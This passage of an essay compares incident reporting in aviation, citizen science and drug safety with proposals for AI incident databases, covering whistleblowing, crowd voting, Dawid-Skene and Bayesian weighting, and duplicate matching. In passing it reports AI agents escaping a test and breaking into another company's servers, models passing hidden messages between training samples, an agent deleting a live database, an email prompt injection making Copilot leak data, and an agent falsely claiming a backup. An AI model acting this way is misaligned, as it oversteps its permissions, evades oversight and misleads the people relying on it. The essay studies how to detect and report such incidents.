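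A few users do have something to lose by reporting. A lawyer who reports that a chatbot invented a court case may have to admit filing it without checking. Outside researchers who test AI systems for flaws face a different risk, because many AI companies use legal restrictions to discourage such testing. Stanford HAI describes a proposal for safe harbours that would protect researchers acting in good faith from lawsuits and account bans. The pilots' bargain suits these people fairly well, since they too may have broken a rule while finding something useful.

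They also need somewhere to send what they find, because a safe harbour is little use to someone who cannot find the right company to tell. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposes a standard form and a coordination centre that would pass each report to every company affected, because a flaw in one system often turns up in similar ones. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* presents a working demonstration called FLARE-AI, whose developers tested their ideas with hundreds of volunteer testers at the hacker conference DEF CON. Reporters would still need a safe harbour, since a better form does not remove the threat of a lawsuit.

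### Employees

Some misbehaviour is visible only from inside an AI company. For example, in one of six incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, models in training had used an internal software repository as a message board, passing requests and answers between training samples that were supposed to be separate. Employees who can see such misbehaviour usually have a duty to keep their employer's information confidential, and they may fear for their jobs if they report it.

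*OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes an internal reporting process that OpenAI announced along with the incidents. Any employee may flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams review it and assign it to one of three tracks. OpenAI says it will publish cases within six business days if they are ready for disclosure and within 12 if they need a minor investigation. Larger investigations, mostly complex cases that involve other organisations, take longer. Security or legal obligations can delay publication on any track. If the reviewers decide against disclosing a case, an employee who disagrees can take it to senior leadership.

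The process gives employees a recognised place to report and commits the company to deadlines, which is more than most users have. But OpenAI makes every decision internally. Employees report to colleagues, and any appeal goes to the people who run the company, whereas pilots report to an outside agency.

A few weeks later, a dispute over OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, showed how much can depend on unclear rules. In October, OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but it did not say publicly what each researcher had done.

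Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their own account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then brought in METR, an independent evaluator, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. Korbak said that the reason OpenAI gave for the dismissal was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was the job. According to the letter, the investigation had no precedent and OpenAI was still writing its policies during it.

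Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter says Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing documents and kept managers informed. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked for that access to be removed, but the IT department failed to remove it. Wang accidentally opened a sensitive message and told the executive within minutes. All three denied leaking a story about OpenAI's research to the press, and Balesni wrote on social media that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety before its near-term corporate interests.

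The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI must protect some information, including other companies' data and details of security weaknesses, and a good motive does not entitle an employee to share it. Neither side says the dismissals were a response to a report made under the September process. But if the letter is accurate about Wang, she admitted an inadvertent breach straight away, which is roughly what ASRS rewards.

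Korbak and colleagues also say the firings have made former colleagues afraid to speak. They offer no measure of this, but it is plausible even if OpenAI's findings are correct. A pilot can read the conditions for leniency before deciding whether to report, whereas an OpenAI employee who had only the company's public statement could not tell which action the company considered unacceptable. The letter asks OpenAI to explain clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. At the end of October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect the company's whistleblowers, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026).

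### Developers

AI developers know the most about their systems' failures, but a written account of a failure can help someone sue them. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, gives this as the main reason companies have not shared incidents as he hoped they would when he founded the AI Incident Database. A person has to prove harm to win damages, and an incident record documents harm. In an American lawsuit, the other side can demand such records, and the more candid and detailed they are, the more they help its lawyers.

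The legal risk has grown. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar cases pending. McGregor also points to product-liability suits against OpenAI and a settlement by the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide. Many companies keep user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes as incident reports without using the word "harm". McGregor advises having a company's own lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements in a way that does not add to its liability.

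That might well make one company's product safer, but it would do little for other developers, who would not learn what went wrong, or for an injured user who needs the record to prove a claim.

McGregor recommends that governments start with security incidents, where there is a long tradition of sharing information and less political resistance. He sees some promise in H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026. It would define terms such as hazard, accident, failure and security incident, and create a path to federal incident reporting that begins with voluntary steps. McGregor expects a difficult political fight over the definitions and thresholds. By his account, the bill would give companies somewhere to report incidents, though having somewhere to report is not in itself a reason to do so.

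In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a technology industry group of more than 120 organisations including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, published a draft proposal for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites ASRS as an example and says that SAFE would aim at learning rather than blame. Members would report confidentially, and SAFE would look for recurring failures and recommend fixes. The alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, presents the scheme as a request for comments.

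Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) gives the main terms. Members would have to report an AI system that enters another organisation's computers without permission, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it shouldn't be there. They would send SAFE a first report within four business days and keep records of the agent's prompts, actions and permissions as evidence. They would have to report an incident even if the agent mistook a real system for a simulation.

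Members would also report certain near misses. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs expects these reports to be the most valuable part (quoted in Muncaster, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, 2026). An agent that tests a boundary and fails rarely makes the news, but other companies running similar agents would want to know about it.

SAFE copies the confidentiality of ASRS without its other protections. Axios notes that SAFE has no formal safe harbour for companies that disclose damaging details. Its backers are relying on cybersecurity's existing habit of sharing information about threats. That habit may not carry over easily, because companies that share cyber threats are describing what criminals did, while a SAFE report would often describe what the company's own product did to a third party.

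Accascina, the pilot who strayed into the wrong airspace, objects that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA. The draft builds the scheme around the participating organisations and admits governments only as observers. Accascina would keep individual reports confidential but publish the lessons by default, and would not let the company involved decide alone whether publication is safe. Otherwise, people outside the membership would keep making mistakes that the members already understood.

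In a reader comment on CircleID, Justin Philip Flores doubts that, after the containment failures of summer 2026, lawmakers or voters would accept the obvious remedy for the missing safe harbour, which is to give developers immunity as well. His doubt is reasonable, because the pilots' waiver covers only a regulator's fine or suspension for an inadvertent mistake without an accident, and an injured passenger can still sue. Developers mainly fear lawsuits, and immunity from those would shift the cost of a failure from the company that built and sold the product to the person it harmed.

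Flores also points out that air traffic controllers can see what an aircraft is doing whether or not the pilot files a report. This is why the FAA can be lenient and why pilots want the leniency. An AI developer often holds the only logs, so there may be no penalty to waive if it doesn't report an incident, and any report it does file may be the only evidence anyone has.

A law could offer companies something narrower and closer to what pilots get. If a company reported a near miss within days, the law would keep the report itself out of court but leave the underlying logs and messages available as evidence. People with claims against the company would be no worse off than if it hadn't reported. Still, the offer would appeal mainly to companies that expected someone else to find out. Hugging Face could detect the July break-in itself, and by Flores's account it did so five days before OpenAI's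 disclosure. But when a model misbehaves entirely within its developer's own systems, there is no outside victim to notice.

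## Judging whether a report is reliable

Whoever receives a report has to decide how far to believe it. Zooniverse can ask more people to look at the same photograph, but eBird's reviewers and drug safety staff usually have only one person's account. Reports about AI systems often fall in between, because anyone can read the transcript of a conversation but only one person may know how it came about.

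### Asking many people about one photograph

Snapshot Serengeti is a Zooniverse project in which volunteers identify wild animals in Tanzania's Serengeti National Park. *Snapshot Serengeti, high-frequency annotated camera trap images of 40 mammalian species* (Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues, 2015) describes its first three years. Up to 225 cameras, triggered by heat and movement, produced 1.2 million sets of one to three photographs. About three-quarters of the sets showed no animal, because heat or moving vegetation had triggered the camera. For each set, volunteers chose from a list of 48 species and groups or pressed a button marked "nothing here". More than 28,000 registered volunteers and about 40,000 unregistered ones took part.

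The website stopped showing a set of pictures if the first five volunteers all saw nothing, if ten volunteers in total saw nothing, or if ten agreed on the species. Otherwise it kept showing the set until 25 people had named an animal, and the species with the most votes became the answer. Volunteers had no "I don't know" button because people testing an early version had pressed it too often, so the researchers used disagreement among volunteers to find the difficult pictures.

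Experts checked 4,149 of the sets and agreed with the crowd on 96.6%. They marked 30 of the 142 sets on which they differed as impossible. One of those 30 showed a duiker, a small antelope missing from the list of 48, so no number of volunteers could have given the right answer. An AI incident form with a fixed list of failure types would have the same problem with a new type of failure.

A later analysis, *A generalized approach for producing, quantifying, and validating citizen science data* (Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues, 2016), examined pictures that appeared to contain only one species. A single volunteer was right about 85% of the time, five volunteers together about 90% and ten about 95%. The full crowd, with a median of 27 volunteers per picture, matched the expert panel's answers on 97.9% of pictures. Individual experts matched the panel on 96.6%, partly because people who look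 through thousands of photographs get tired and click on the wrong animal.

Simple arithmetic explains why voting helps. Suppose that five volunteers are each right 80% of the time, and that one person's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. The majority is right if at least three of the five are right:

- all five right: 0.8⁵ = 0.3277
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.4096
- exactly three right: 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.2048

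These add up to 0.9421, so the majority is right about 94% of the time.

Suppose instead that one photograph in five is so misleading that everyone mistakes the jackal in it for a fox, and that everyone gets the other four right. Each volunteer is still right 80% of the time, but the majority is now right only 80% of the time too, and adding fifty more volunteers would not improve that.

The Serengeti volunteers fell in between. The majority of five people who are each right 85% of the time would be right about 97% of the time if their mistakes were independent, but five volunteers reached only 90%, probably because they tended to get the same difficult pictures wrong. The crowd correctly identified every giraffe but only about 70% of jackals and half of aardwolves. For the very rare civets, genets and striped hyenas, accuracy stayed low even after 30 votes. Volunteers get little practice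 with rare animals and are also especially keen to report them.

Disagreement among volunteers gives some warning of these errors. Swanson and colleagues scored each picture from 0, when all the volunteers named the same animal, to 1, when they split evenly among several. The volunteers' answer was right for 99.8% of the pictures that scored below 0.5 and 71% of those that scored above 0.75. An expert with limited time can therefore check the disputed pictures and leave the rest. This method misses pictures that all the volunteers misidentify in the same way, because those produce no disagreement.

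### Giving better judges more weight

A simple vote counts a careless volunteer as much as a careful one. Weighting the votes by skill is an obvious improvement, but skill is harder to measure when nobody knows the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way to estimate observers' error rates in this situation for patients' medical records, where several observers may record the same fact differently.

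Their method alternates between estimating the answers and estimating the observers' error rates. *DAiSEE* (2016), a collection of video clips that people labelled for boredom, confusion and similar states, used it in the following steps:

1. Use everyone's labels to estimate the most likely answer for each clip.
2. Compare each person's labels with those answers to estimate how often that person errs.
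3. Estimate the answers again, taking the error rates into account.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the error rates are low enough or the program reaches a set number of rounds.

The method estimates a separate error rate for each kind of answer. A volunteer who often calls jackals foxes but never mistakes a lion would have little influence on how jackals are classified and a lot on how lions are. For Snapshot Serengeti, Swanson and colleagues cite another team that weighted volunteers by their individual accuracy and reached 98%, compared with about 97% for the simple vote.

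The Dawid-Skene model assumes that, for any given true answer, observers make their mistakes independently. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this a very useful simplification of reality. If most volunteers make the same mistake, the model will probably treat it as the correct answer and rate the few who were right as less reliable.

A later model called GLAD also estimates how difficult each item is, so that a vote on a hard picture counts for less. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes both models as ways to combine the judgements of several language models. Independence is doubtful there too, because models that learned from much the same text may misread a passage in the same way. The problem would also affect any AI incident project that replaced human reviewers with a panel of language models. (The Loss of Control Observatory already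 uses a language model to score posts.)

Space Warps, another Zooniverse project, measures skill more directly by testing volunteers as they work. They look for gravitational lenses, which are massive galaxies whose gravity bends the light of something behind them into arcs or multiple images. The team cut a survey of the sky into about 430,000 pictures, and around 37,000 volunteers made 11 million classifications in eight months (Marshall, Verma and colleagues, *Space Warps*, 2015). The team also mixed in test pictures, some with simulated lenses and some that experts had found to contain no lenses. These made up two in five of the pictures a beginner saw, and eventually one in ten. After each test picture, the website showed the volunteer whether the answer was right.

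The software used the tests to estimate how often each volunteer spotted a lens and how often each correctly passed over a picture without one. After each vote, it used Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, to update the probability that the picture contained a lens.

Suppose that 1% of pictures contain a lens, and that each volunteer says yes to 90% of the pictures with a lens and 10% of those without. Out of 1,000 pictures, 10 have a lens and 990 do not. The first volunteer says yes to 9 of the 10 and 99 of the 990, so a picture with one yes vote has a 9 in 108 chance of containing a lens, or about 8%. A second volunteer says yes to 90% of those 9 and 10% of those 99, which leaves 8.1 real lenses and 9.9 false alarms and raises the probability to 45%. After a third yes, 7.29 real lenses and 0.99 false alarms remain, so the probability is 88%.

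A no from one of these volunteers would exactly cancel a yes. Marshall and colleagues point out that even a volunteer who was always wrong would be useful, because the software would learn to reverse their answers.

Real lenses are much rarer than 1%, and Space Warps started each picture at a probability of 2 in 10,000. From there, a picture would need six yes votes in a row from the volunteers in the example to pass 95%, the point at which the software marked it as a candidate. The software dropped a picture when its probability fell below one in ten million. About ten votes were usually enough to decide either way.

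The system found about 90% of the simulated lenses, compared with less than 80% when the researchers counted all votes equally. But they had chosen simulations that were fairly easy to see. A later search, *Survey of Gravitationally-lensed Objects in HSC Imaging (SuGOHI)* (2020), kept 90% of the easy simulated lenses but only a third of the hard ones. Weighting votes by skill doesn't help much when a lens is so faint that even skilled volunteers miss it.

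Volunteers could also read a discussion of a picture before they voted, so their votes were not strictly independent. If the second volunteer in the example had copied the first, the probability would still be 8%, but the software would calculate 45%.

A group that reviews AI transcripts could test its reviewers in the same way. It could mix in some conversations where researchers had told a model to hide a mistake and others where the model had made an honest mistake. The group would then know which reviewers miss concealment and which report it when there is none. Like the simulated lenses, though, these tests would only measure how well reviewers spot the kinds of concealment the researchers had thought of.

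### When a true report looks wrong

Most eBird records have only one witness, so eBird can't check them by vote. It compares each record with what people normally see in that place at that time of year. *How eBird Vermont Checks Your Observations* (Massa, 2025) explains how this works in Vermont. For each county or group of counties, reviewers maintain a filter, which is a spreadsheet of the highest number of each species they would expect on a single checklist at each date. The limit is zero for a bird that doesn't normally occur in the region or should be elsewhere in that season. If an entry exceeds the limit, the app asks for supporting comments and the record goes to a volunteer reviewer with expert knowledge of the area.

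The reviewer may accept the record because it comes with a photograph, a sound recording or a good description, or because other people have already seen the same bird. The reviewer may also know that the observer is careful, and Cornell's handbook allows a lower standard of evidence for such people when the bird is only mildly unusual, although Massa says people can disagree about who qualifies. Otherwise the reviewer emails the observer to ask for details. If the observer doesn't reply within 14 days, the record normally stays out of the public data, but it remains on the observer's own list, and better evidence can reverse the decision later.

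Massa gives the example of a birder who really sees an eastern wood-pewee in March, well before the species normally arrives, and writes only "I know what I saw!" A sensible reviewer would reject this report. The public data would then lack a real early arrival, and the birder may feel slighted and stop contributing. Reviewers also accept mistaken reports, for example when a starling imitates a pewee well enough for a short recording to convince them.

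Some filters cover such large areas that they flag ordinary birds. Virginia had about 20 regional filters in 2015, according to the Virginia Department of Wildlife Resources, and an engineer who works on them wants to add smaller regions and perhaps filter by elevation. Filtering by elevation would greatly reduce false flags in places such as the Blue Ridge Mountains.

A filter also misses mistakes that look plausible. If someone sees a rare woodpecker and reports it as the common one, the filter doesn't flag the record and nobody asks about it. Swanson and colleagues regard this as a serious weakness of checking only surprising records. Such checks remove more of the false surprising records than the false routine ones, which shifts the data somewhat toward what the reviewers expected.

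An AI incident database that rejected reports of behaviour nobody had seen before would reject the first report of any new danger. eBird asks for more evidence and keeps the unconfirmed record, which is much safer than deleting it. It also sends out alerts about rare birds before the reviewers have finished, so other birders can go and look for themselves, and the bird may still be there the next morning. AI databases mostly lack this advantage.

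### Grading a drug report

Drug safety staff can't examine a rash that has healed, so they start by checking whether the report contains enough information to assess. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre gives each report in VigiBase a completeness score, which starts at 1 and falls for each missing detail, such as the patient's age, the dose, the reason for taking the drug or what happened to the patient afterwards. The largest deduction is for leaving out the time between taking the drug and the start of the reaction, because without it nobody can tell whether the drug came first. The score measures only how detailed a report is, so a report with a high score may still be false.

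Staff then judge how likely it is that the drug caused the reaction. The World Health Organization's scheme has four grades, "certain", "probable", "possible" and "unlikely", and two labels for reports that lack the information to decide. Other assessors use the Naranjo scale, a list of ten questions that researchers in Canada published in 1981 because experts who judged the same case often disagreed. They rate the drug as a definite cause if the answers total 9 points or more, a probable cause at 5 to 8, a possible cause at 1 to 4 and a doubtful cause at zero or less.

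Suppose a patient developed a rash two days after starting a new tablet. The report scores 2 points because the rash followed the tablet, 1 because it cleared when the patient stopped taking the tablet, and 2 because the doctor ruled out other causes. The total is 5, so the tablet is a probable cause. If the report had shown only that the rash followed the tablet, the total would be 2 and the tablet only a possible cause.

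Earlier reports of the same reaction would add just 1 point, so a reaction nobody has reported before can still reach "probable". The scale therefore penalizes unexpected reports less than eBird's filters do. If the rash returned when the patient took the tablet again, that would add 2 points. Taking the tablet again is the nearest thing to repeating the event, but doctors rarely try it on purpose because the second reaction could be worse.

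Much of this applies to AI. Someone assessing a report about an AI agent can ask whether the damage came after the agent acted, whether it stopped when the user switched the agent off, and whether it happened again when the user switched it back on. Another program, a failed network connection or the user's own command might also explain the damage. But the Naranjo scale depends on the patient and doctor describing what happened honestly, and a convincing report of a made-up rash would get the same 5 points as a true one.

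### One witness and a transcript

In the earlier example, an AI agent deleted a folder of family photographs and then falsely told the owner that it had made a backup. If the owner sends a transcript to an incident database, twenty reviewers may all agree that the agent made a false claim. But they are all reading the same document, so if the owner altered it or left something out, all twenty will be wrong. Adding reviewers makes the reading of the transcript more reliable but provides no further evidence that the conversation took place.

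Screenshots and chat logs are easy to forge. Anyone can use a web browser's developer tools to change the words on a page before taking a screenshot, and a chatbot can write a convincing log of a session that never happened. A link to a conversation on the AI company's own website is better evidence of the wording, because the user can't edit that page as easily.

Even a genuine transcript can mislead if it is incomplete. It may omit an earlier message in which the user asked the chatbot to play a dishonest character, or instructions from the app's developer that the user never saw. If the report involves an agent, the transcript may also leave out the commands the agent ran and the error messages it received, which investigators often need most.

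If an investigator reruns the prompt and the model repeats the behaviour, the report becomes much more credible. Failing to reproduce it is weaker evidence against the report. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The company may also have updated the model since the report, and the files on the user's laptop will have changed. Rare behaviour is hard to reproduce even under identical conditions. If an agent hides a failed command in one session out of 1,000, there is about a 90% chance that it won't do so in any of 100 reruns. An investigator would need about 3,000 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

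Even if the transcript is genuine and complete, the false claim about the backup could have several explanations. The backup command may have failed without an error message, so the agent had no sign of a problem. The agent may never have run the command and written the sort of summary that usually follows such a task. Or it may have received an error message and concealed the failure. People usually mean only the last of these by deception, but the owner would see the same sentence in every case. The agent's log could at least show whether the command ran and what it returned. If the log includes the model's written reasoning, that may help to distinguish a careless summary from a deliberately false one, although such reasoning is not always a faithful account of why a model did something.

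Reviewers also have to assess reports written by language models. Some of these are honest, since a person who finds it hard to write in English may ask a chatbot for help. But language models also make it easy to invent reports in bulk. In an afternoon, one person could produce twenty accounts in different styles and under different names, and they would look like the work of twenty witnesses. Scoring reports for completeness gives little protection, because a model can fill in every box with something plausible. Drug regulators ask for a reporter they can contact, which makes mass fabrication harder, and AI databases could do the same. A stronger check would be to compare the report with records that the reporter did not write, such as the company's logs or a laptop's file history.

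### What makes an AI report checkable

*The Agent Incident Registry* shows how much an editor can check from public sources alone. It contains 487 records from 2022 to 2026, covering both things AI agents did and weaknesses researchers demonstrated. The curators required every record to have at least one source they could retrieve and an exact quotation that establishes the event. They preferred statements from companies, researchers, courts and regulators. For 30 records they relied on a secondary report and marked their confidence as medium. They also had 52 leads with no source they could retrieve, which they kept separate and left out of all their statistics.

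The curators acknowledge that a quotation proves that somebody made a claim but not that every detail is true. One of their records concerns a coding agent on Replit, a programming platform, that reportedly deleted a live database during a change freeze in July 2025. The quotation lets a reader confirm that the source describes the deletion, but an investigator would need Replit's logs to find out what the agent did and why.

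The registry separates actual harm from demonstrations. In June 2025, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak private data. The title of a paper on the attack calls it a "real-world exploit", but the curators recorded it as a demonstration because nobody had documented harm to a customer. They also record whether the agent acted, a person acted on what an AI had written, or the AI was itself the target. The choice among these three was debatable in 113 of the 487 records. Depending on how the curators settled those cases, the share of agent actions that did real harm ranged from 27% to 42%.

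A second person checked all the records but could see the first person's labels. Because this check was not independent, the curators don't report how often the two agreed. Their employer sells security products for AI agents, which they disclose as a conflict of interest.

When a source doesn't mention something, the registry records it as unknown. In 390 of the 487 records, the sources do not describe how the safeguards performed, and the curators could not establish for any record what access the agent had to its tools. Leaving these fields blank might have suggested that there were no safeguards.

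Sidhu and colleagues propose a form for people who report incidents directly to an outside body. Such a body could ask them for details that never reach the news. Reporters give their name, role and contact details, and say whether this is a first, follow-up or final report. They give the dates when the incident started, was detected and ended, and mark each as known, estimated or unknown. They also give the model's name and version, and describe how it was being used, how much it could do on its own and which outside tools it could reach.

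On the form, reporters are meant to describe what the system did or failed to do, without explaining the cause. The owner of the photographs would write that the agent deleted the folder and then said a backup existed. Any suspicion that the agent lied belongs in a later section on possible causes, which also covers problems with data, user behaviour and system setup. This should make an ordinary error less likely to be recorded as deception. However, the form appears to require the model's version, which people using an AI through someone else's app often cannot find out.

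| What a checker needs | *The Agent Incident Registry* | Sidhu and colleagues' form |
|---|---|---|
| Original evidence | A retrievable source and an exact quotation | No field for a transcript or log |
| What happened, apart from why | Separate fields for who acted, how it began and the outcome | Observed behaviour first, suspected causes later |
| Details for a rerun | Type of system, its abilities and what set off the event | Model name and version, actual use, tools and autonomy |
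| Gaps in knowledge | "Unknown" where the source is silent | Dates and numbers marked as known, estimated or unknown |
| A link to later evidence | A permanent record number | An incident number shared by follow-up reports |

The form's most important gap is that it has no place for the transcript or log. In their guidelines for companies, Sidhu and colleagues do recommend logging a system's inputs, outputs, model version and settings, and storing the logs so that any unauthorised change can be detected. If the form included a session number, an investigator could, with the owner's permission, ask the company for that session's log and see whether the agent ever tried to make a backup.

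An outside investigator would still have to trust the company not to change the log before handing it over. The company could reduce this worry by giving the user a short code, calculated from the full log, at the end of each session. If anyone changed the log later, the code would no longer match. Users could safely keep or publish the code because it would reveal nothing about the session. The log, however, may contain medical questions, passwords or other people's messages. Sidhu and colleagues note that attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information from data that a company has tried to make anonymous, so removing names is not always enough.

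## Merging reports of the same event

When a patient reacts badly to a drug, the patient, a nurse and a hospital doctor may each report it. If the doctor also describes the case in a medical journal, several drug companies may read the article and file their own reports. The people who run the database then have to work out that all these reports concern one patient. They may count the same event several times if they miss the duplicates, or merge separate events if they match reports too readily.

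### False signals and hidden ones

Unmerged duplicates can suggest a danger that doesn't exist. Statistical screening may flag a drug and a reaction on as few as three reports (Norén, 2005, *Statistical methods for large scale exploratory analysis of post-marketing drug safety data*), so two extra copies of one report can be enough to start an investigation. FDA researchers reviewed 141 American reports of low platelet counts after quinine and found that 28 were duplicates. In a more extreme example, what looked like 20 reports of a very rare reaction all described a single case (cited in Tregunno, Fink and colleagues, 2014, *Performance of Probabilistic Method to Detect Duplicate Individual Case Safety Reports*).

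The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module VI Addendum I* (2017) warns that duplicates can also hide a danger. Screening usually compares the reports about one drug with the rest of the database. If many copies of one patient's liver failure are entered under drug A, liver failure looks more common across the database, and a real excess under drug B stands out less.

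Some kinds of report are much more likely than others to be duplicated. Tregunno and colleagues searched VigiBase for duplicates among reports from 2000 to 2010. Only about half of the reports contained enough detail to compare, and 2.5% of those were suspected duplicates. The figure was 11% for cases from the medical literature and 5% for deaths, but only 0.5% for reports from patients and other members of the public. The researchers think that more people report a serious reaction, so the most serious cases are among the most likely to be counted twice.

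Matching reports too loosely can do just as much damage. In *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance*, Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues (2026) ran an older version of VigiBase's matching program on all 19,042 reports from one African country. Keeping one report from each group of suspected duplicates would have left 13,363. A doctor checked 15 of the matched pairs and found no true duplicates. With such a small sample, up to about 18% of the matches could still have been real, but most of the 5,679 reports that would have been removed probably described separate patients.

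### Adding up the evidence for a match

The simplest way to find duplicates is to compare reports using a rule. *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems*, a comparison of four drug-safety databases, looks for pairs of reports that agree on every compared field or differ only by one missing element or a single character. Rules like these miss duplicates when two doctors describe the same patient in different words.

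VigiBase instead uses probabilistic record matching, which adds up the evidence for and against a match. Norén adapted the earlier hit-miss model for this purpose. The model treats each entry on a form as a hit (the true value), a miss (a wrong value) or a blank. For each field, it compares the probability of the two entries if the reports describe the same case with their probability if the reports are unrelated.

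Suppose that two reports name the same drug, which appears in 1 of every 200 reports. If they describe the same patient and nobody has made a mistake, the second report is certain to name that drug too. If they are unrelated, the chance is only 1 in 200. The agreement is therefore 200 times as likely for duplicates. The model expresses this in bits, and each bit doubles the odds that the reports are duplicates:

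log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits

Agreement on something found in 1 of every 4 reports adds only log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Together the two agreements add 9.6 bits, which multiplies the odds by 200 × 4 = 800. This assumes the fields are independent, so the program subtracts bits when they aren't, such as when doctors often prescribe the two matching drugs together.

People do make mistakes on forms, and the full formula allows for this:

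bits for an agreement = −log₂ β + log₂ [1 − c(1 − β) / (1 − b)²]

Here β is the value's share of all completed entries in that field, b is the share of reports that leave the field blank, and c reflects how often known duplicates differ. For drugs, Norén's estimates reduce the 7.6 bits to about 7.3.

A disagreement subtracts more from the score in fields where duplicates rarely disagree. Different drugs subtract 2.3 bits and different sexes 3.2, but different reactions subtract only 0.7, because two doctors may well choose different terms for the same symptoms. A blank field leaves the score unchanged. Near misses in numerical fields can still raise the score. Ages a year apart add a little, as do dates up to 107 days apart.

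Suppose, then, that two reports have these things in common:

- the same full date for the start of the reaction: 12.0 bits
- a drug found in 1 of 200 reports: 7.3 bits
- a rash: 2.8 bits
- the United States as the country: 1.0 bit
- a female patient: 0.7 bits

The total is 23.8 bits, well short of the 37.5 that Norén required. The pair should fall short, because two American women could easily develop a rash from the same drug on the same day. A database of 3 million reports contains about 4.5 trillion possible pairs, so such coincidences are bound to occur. If both women also took an unrelated drug found in only 1 of 20,000 reports, the match would add another 14 bits and put the pair over the threshold.

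Norén tested the method on 1,559 reports from Norway, where the national centre had already identified 19 pairs of duplicates. The program flagged 17 pairs, and 12 of them were among the 19. It found 63% of the known duplicates (its recall), and 71% of the pairs it flagged were known duplicates (its precision). The seven pairs it missed had so many blank fields that there was little to compare.

The highest-scoring pair was not on the Norwegian list. The two reports gave different ages, dates and reactions, but six of the seven drugs matched. When Norén asked, the Norwegian centre confirmed that two doctors at the same hospital had reported the same case. Three other flagged pairs were false matches from a single dentist, who had reported the same reaction to the same drug in several patients.

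### What the newest version changed

The Uppsala Monitoring Centre has used a version of this method, vigiMatch, for over a decade. Its main weakness came from giving more weight to rare agreements. In Norén's original version, two reports from Iceland scored 18.5 bits for their shared country, about half the score needed for a match, while two from the United States scored 1.0. But Icelandic reports are not more likely to be duplicates just because there are few of them. A drug that is rare worldwide can also be common in one country, especially during a mass treatment campaign. If a school gives every pupil the same deworming tablet on the same morning, reports about different children will look much alike.

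Barrett and colleagues' new version, vigiMatch2025, no longer counts the country as evidence of a match, and it measures how rare a drug or reaction is among reports from the same country. It compares all the dates in a report, including those in the written account, and has separate models for drugs and vaccines. It learns from pairs of reports labelled by people how much weight to give each kind of evidence.

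To measure precision, the researchers fed each version random pairs of reports until it had flagged 100 as duplicates, and a doctor judged those. For drugs, the new version went through 20.5 billion pairs to reach 100. They measured recall on lists of duplicates from their own centre and from American, British, Dutch and Spanish authorities.

| | Older version, drugs | New version, drugs | New version, vaccines |
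|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 41% | 54% | 92% |
| Recall, depending on the list | 24–53% | 40–86% | 80–85% |

The new version flagged 409 pairs in the African country where the older one had flagged 42,933. Six of the 15 that the doctor checked were real duplicates. The new version is much better, but nearly half of the pairs of drug reports it flags worldwide are still not duplicates, so deleting one report from every flagged pair would discard many real cases.

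The European Medicines Agency therefore requires a person to confirm each match. Tregunno and colleagues report that British reviewers took about six hours to check 100 groups of suspected duplicates from the older program. They judged 86% to be confirmed or likely duplicates, compared with 64% in Denmark and 33% in Spain. In most of the remaining groups, the reports were related in some other way, such as describing different reactions in one patient or different patients of one doctor.

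When reviewers confirm a match, the agency creates a master case and keeps the original reports underneath it. Its forms have separate fields for duplicates and linked reports, which are distinct cases with something in common. The Norwegian dentist's reports belong in the field for linked reports. They describe separate patients and should all count, but they are weaker evidence than the same number of reports from dentists who have never met.

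AI incident databases would need a similar distinction if they began taking reports directly from users. A company can update an AI agent for everybody on the same day, much as a school gives out tablets. Thousands of people might then report the same version, date and error message, so these details would not show whether two reports came from the same user. The exact time and a session number would be far more useful, but the session number would have to be unique across companies. When Barrett and colleagues first linked reports by case number, they estimated that only 76% of the pairs were duplicates, and noted that unrelated reports can carry the same plain number.

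### Matching articles to incidents

ASRS analysts combine several reports of one event into a single record. If two aircraft pass too close together, both crews and the controller may file reports, and the record can include what each of them saw. AIID editors do much the same when they add news articles to an existing incident number.

Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, tested whether a program could help the editors find that number. They used 3,805 reports that AIID's editors had assigned to 815 incidents. A language model turned the title and text of each report into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and did the same for each incident's title and description. The program then ranked the incidents by how similar their lists were to the report's. The researchers trained the models on three-quarters of the data and kept 475 reports for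 the final test.

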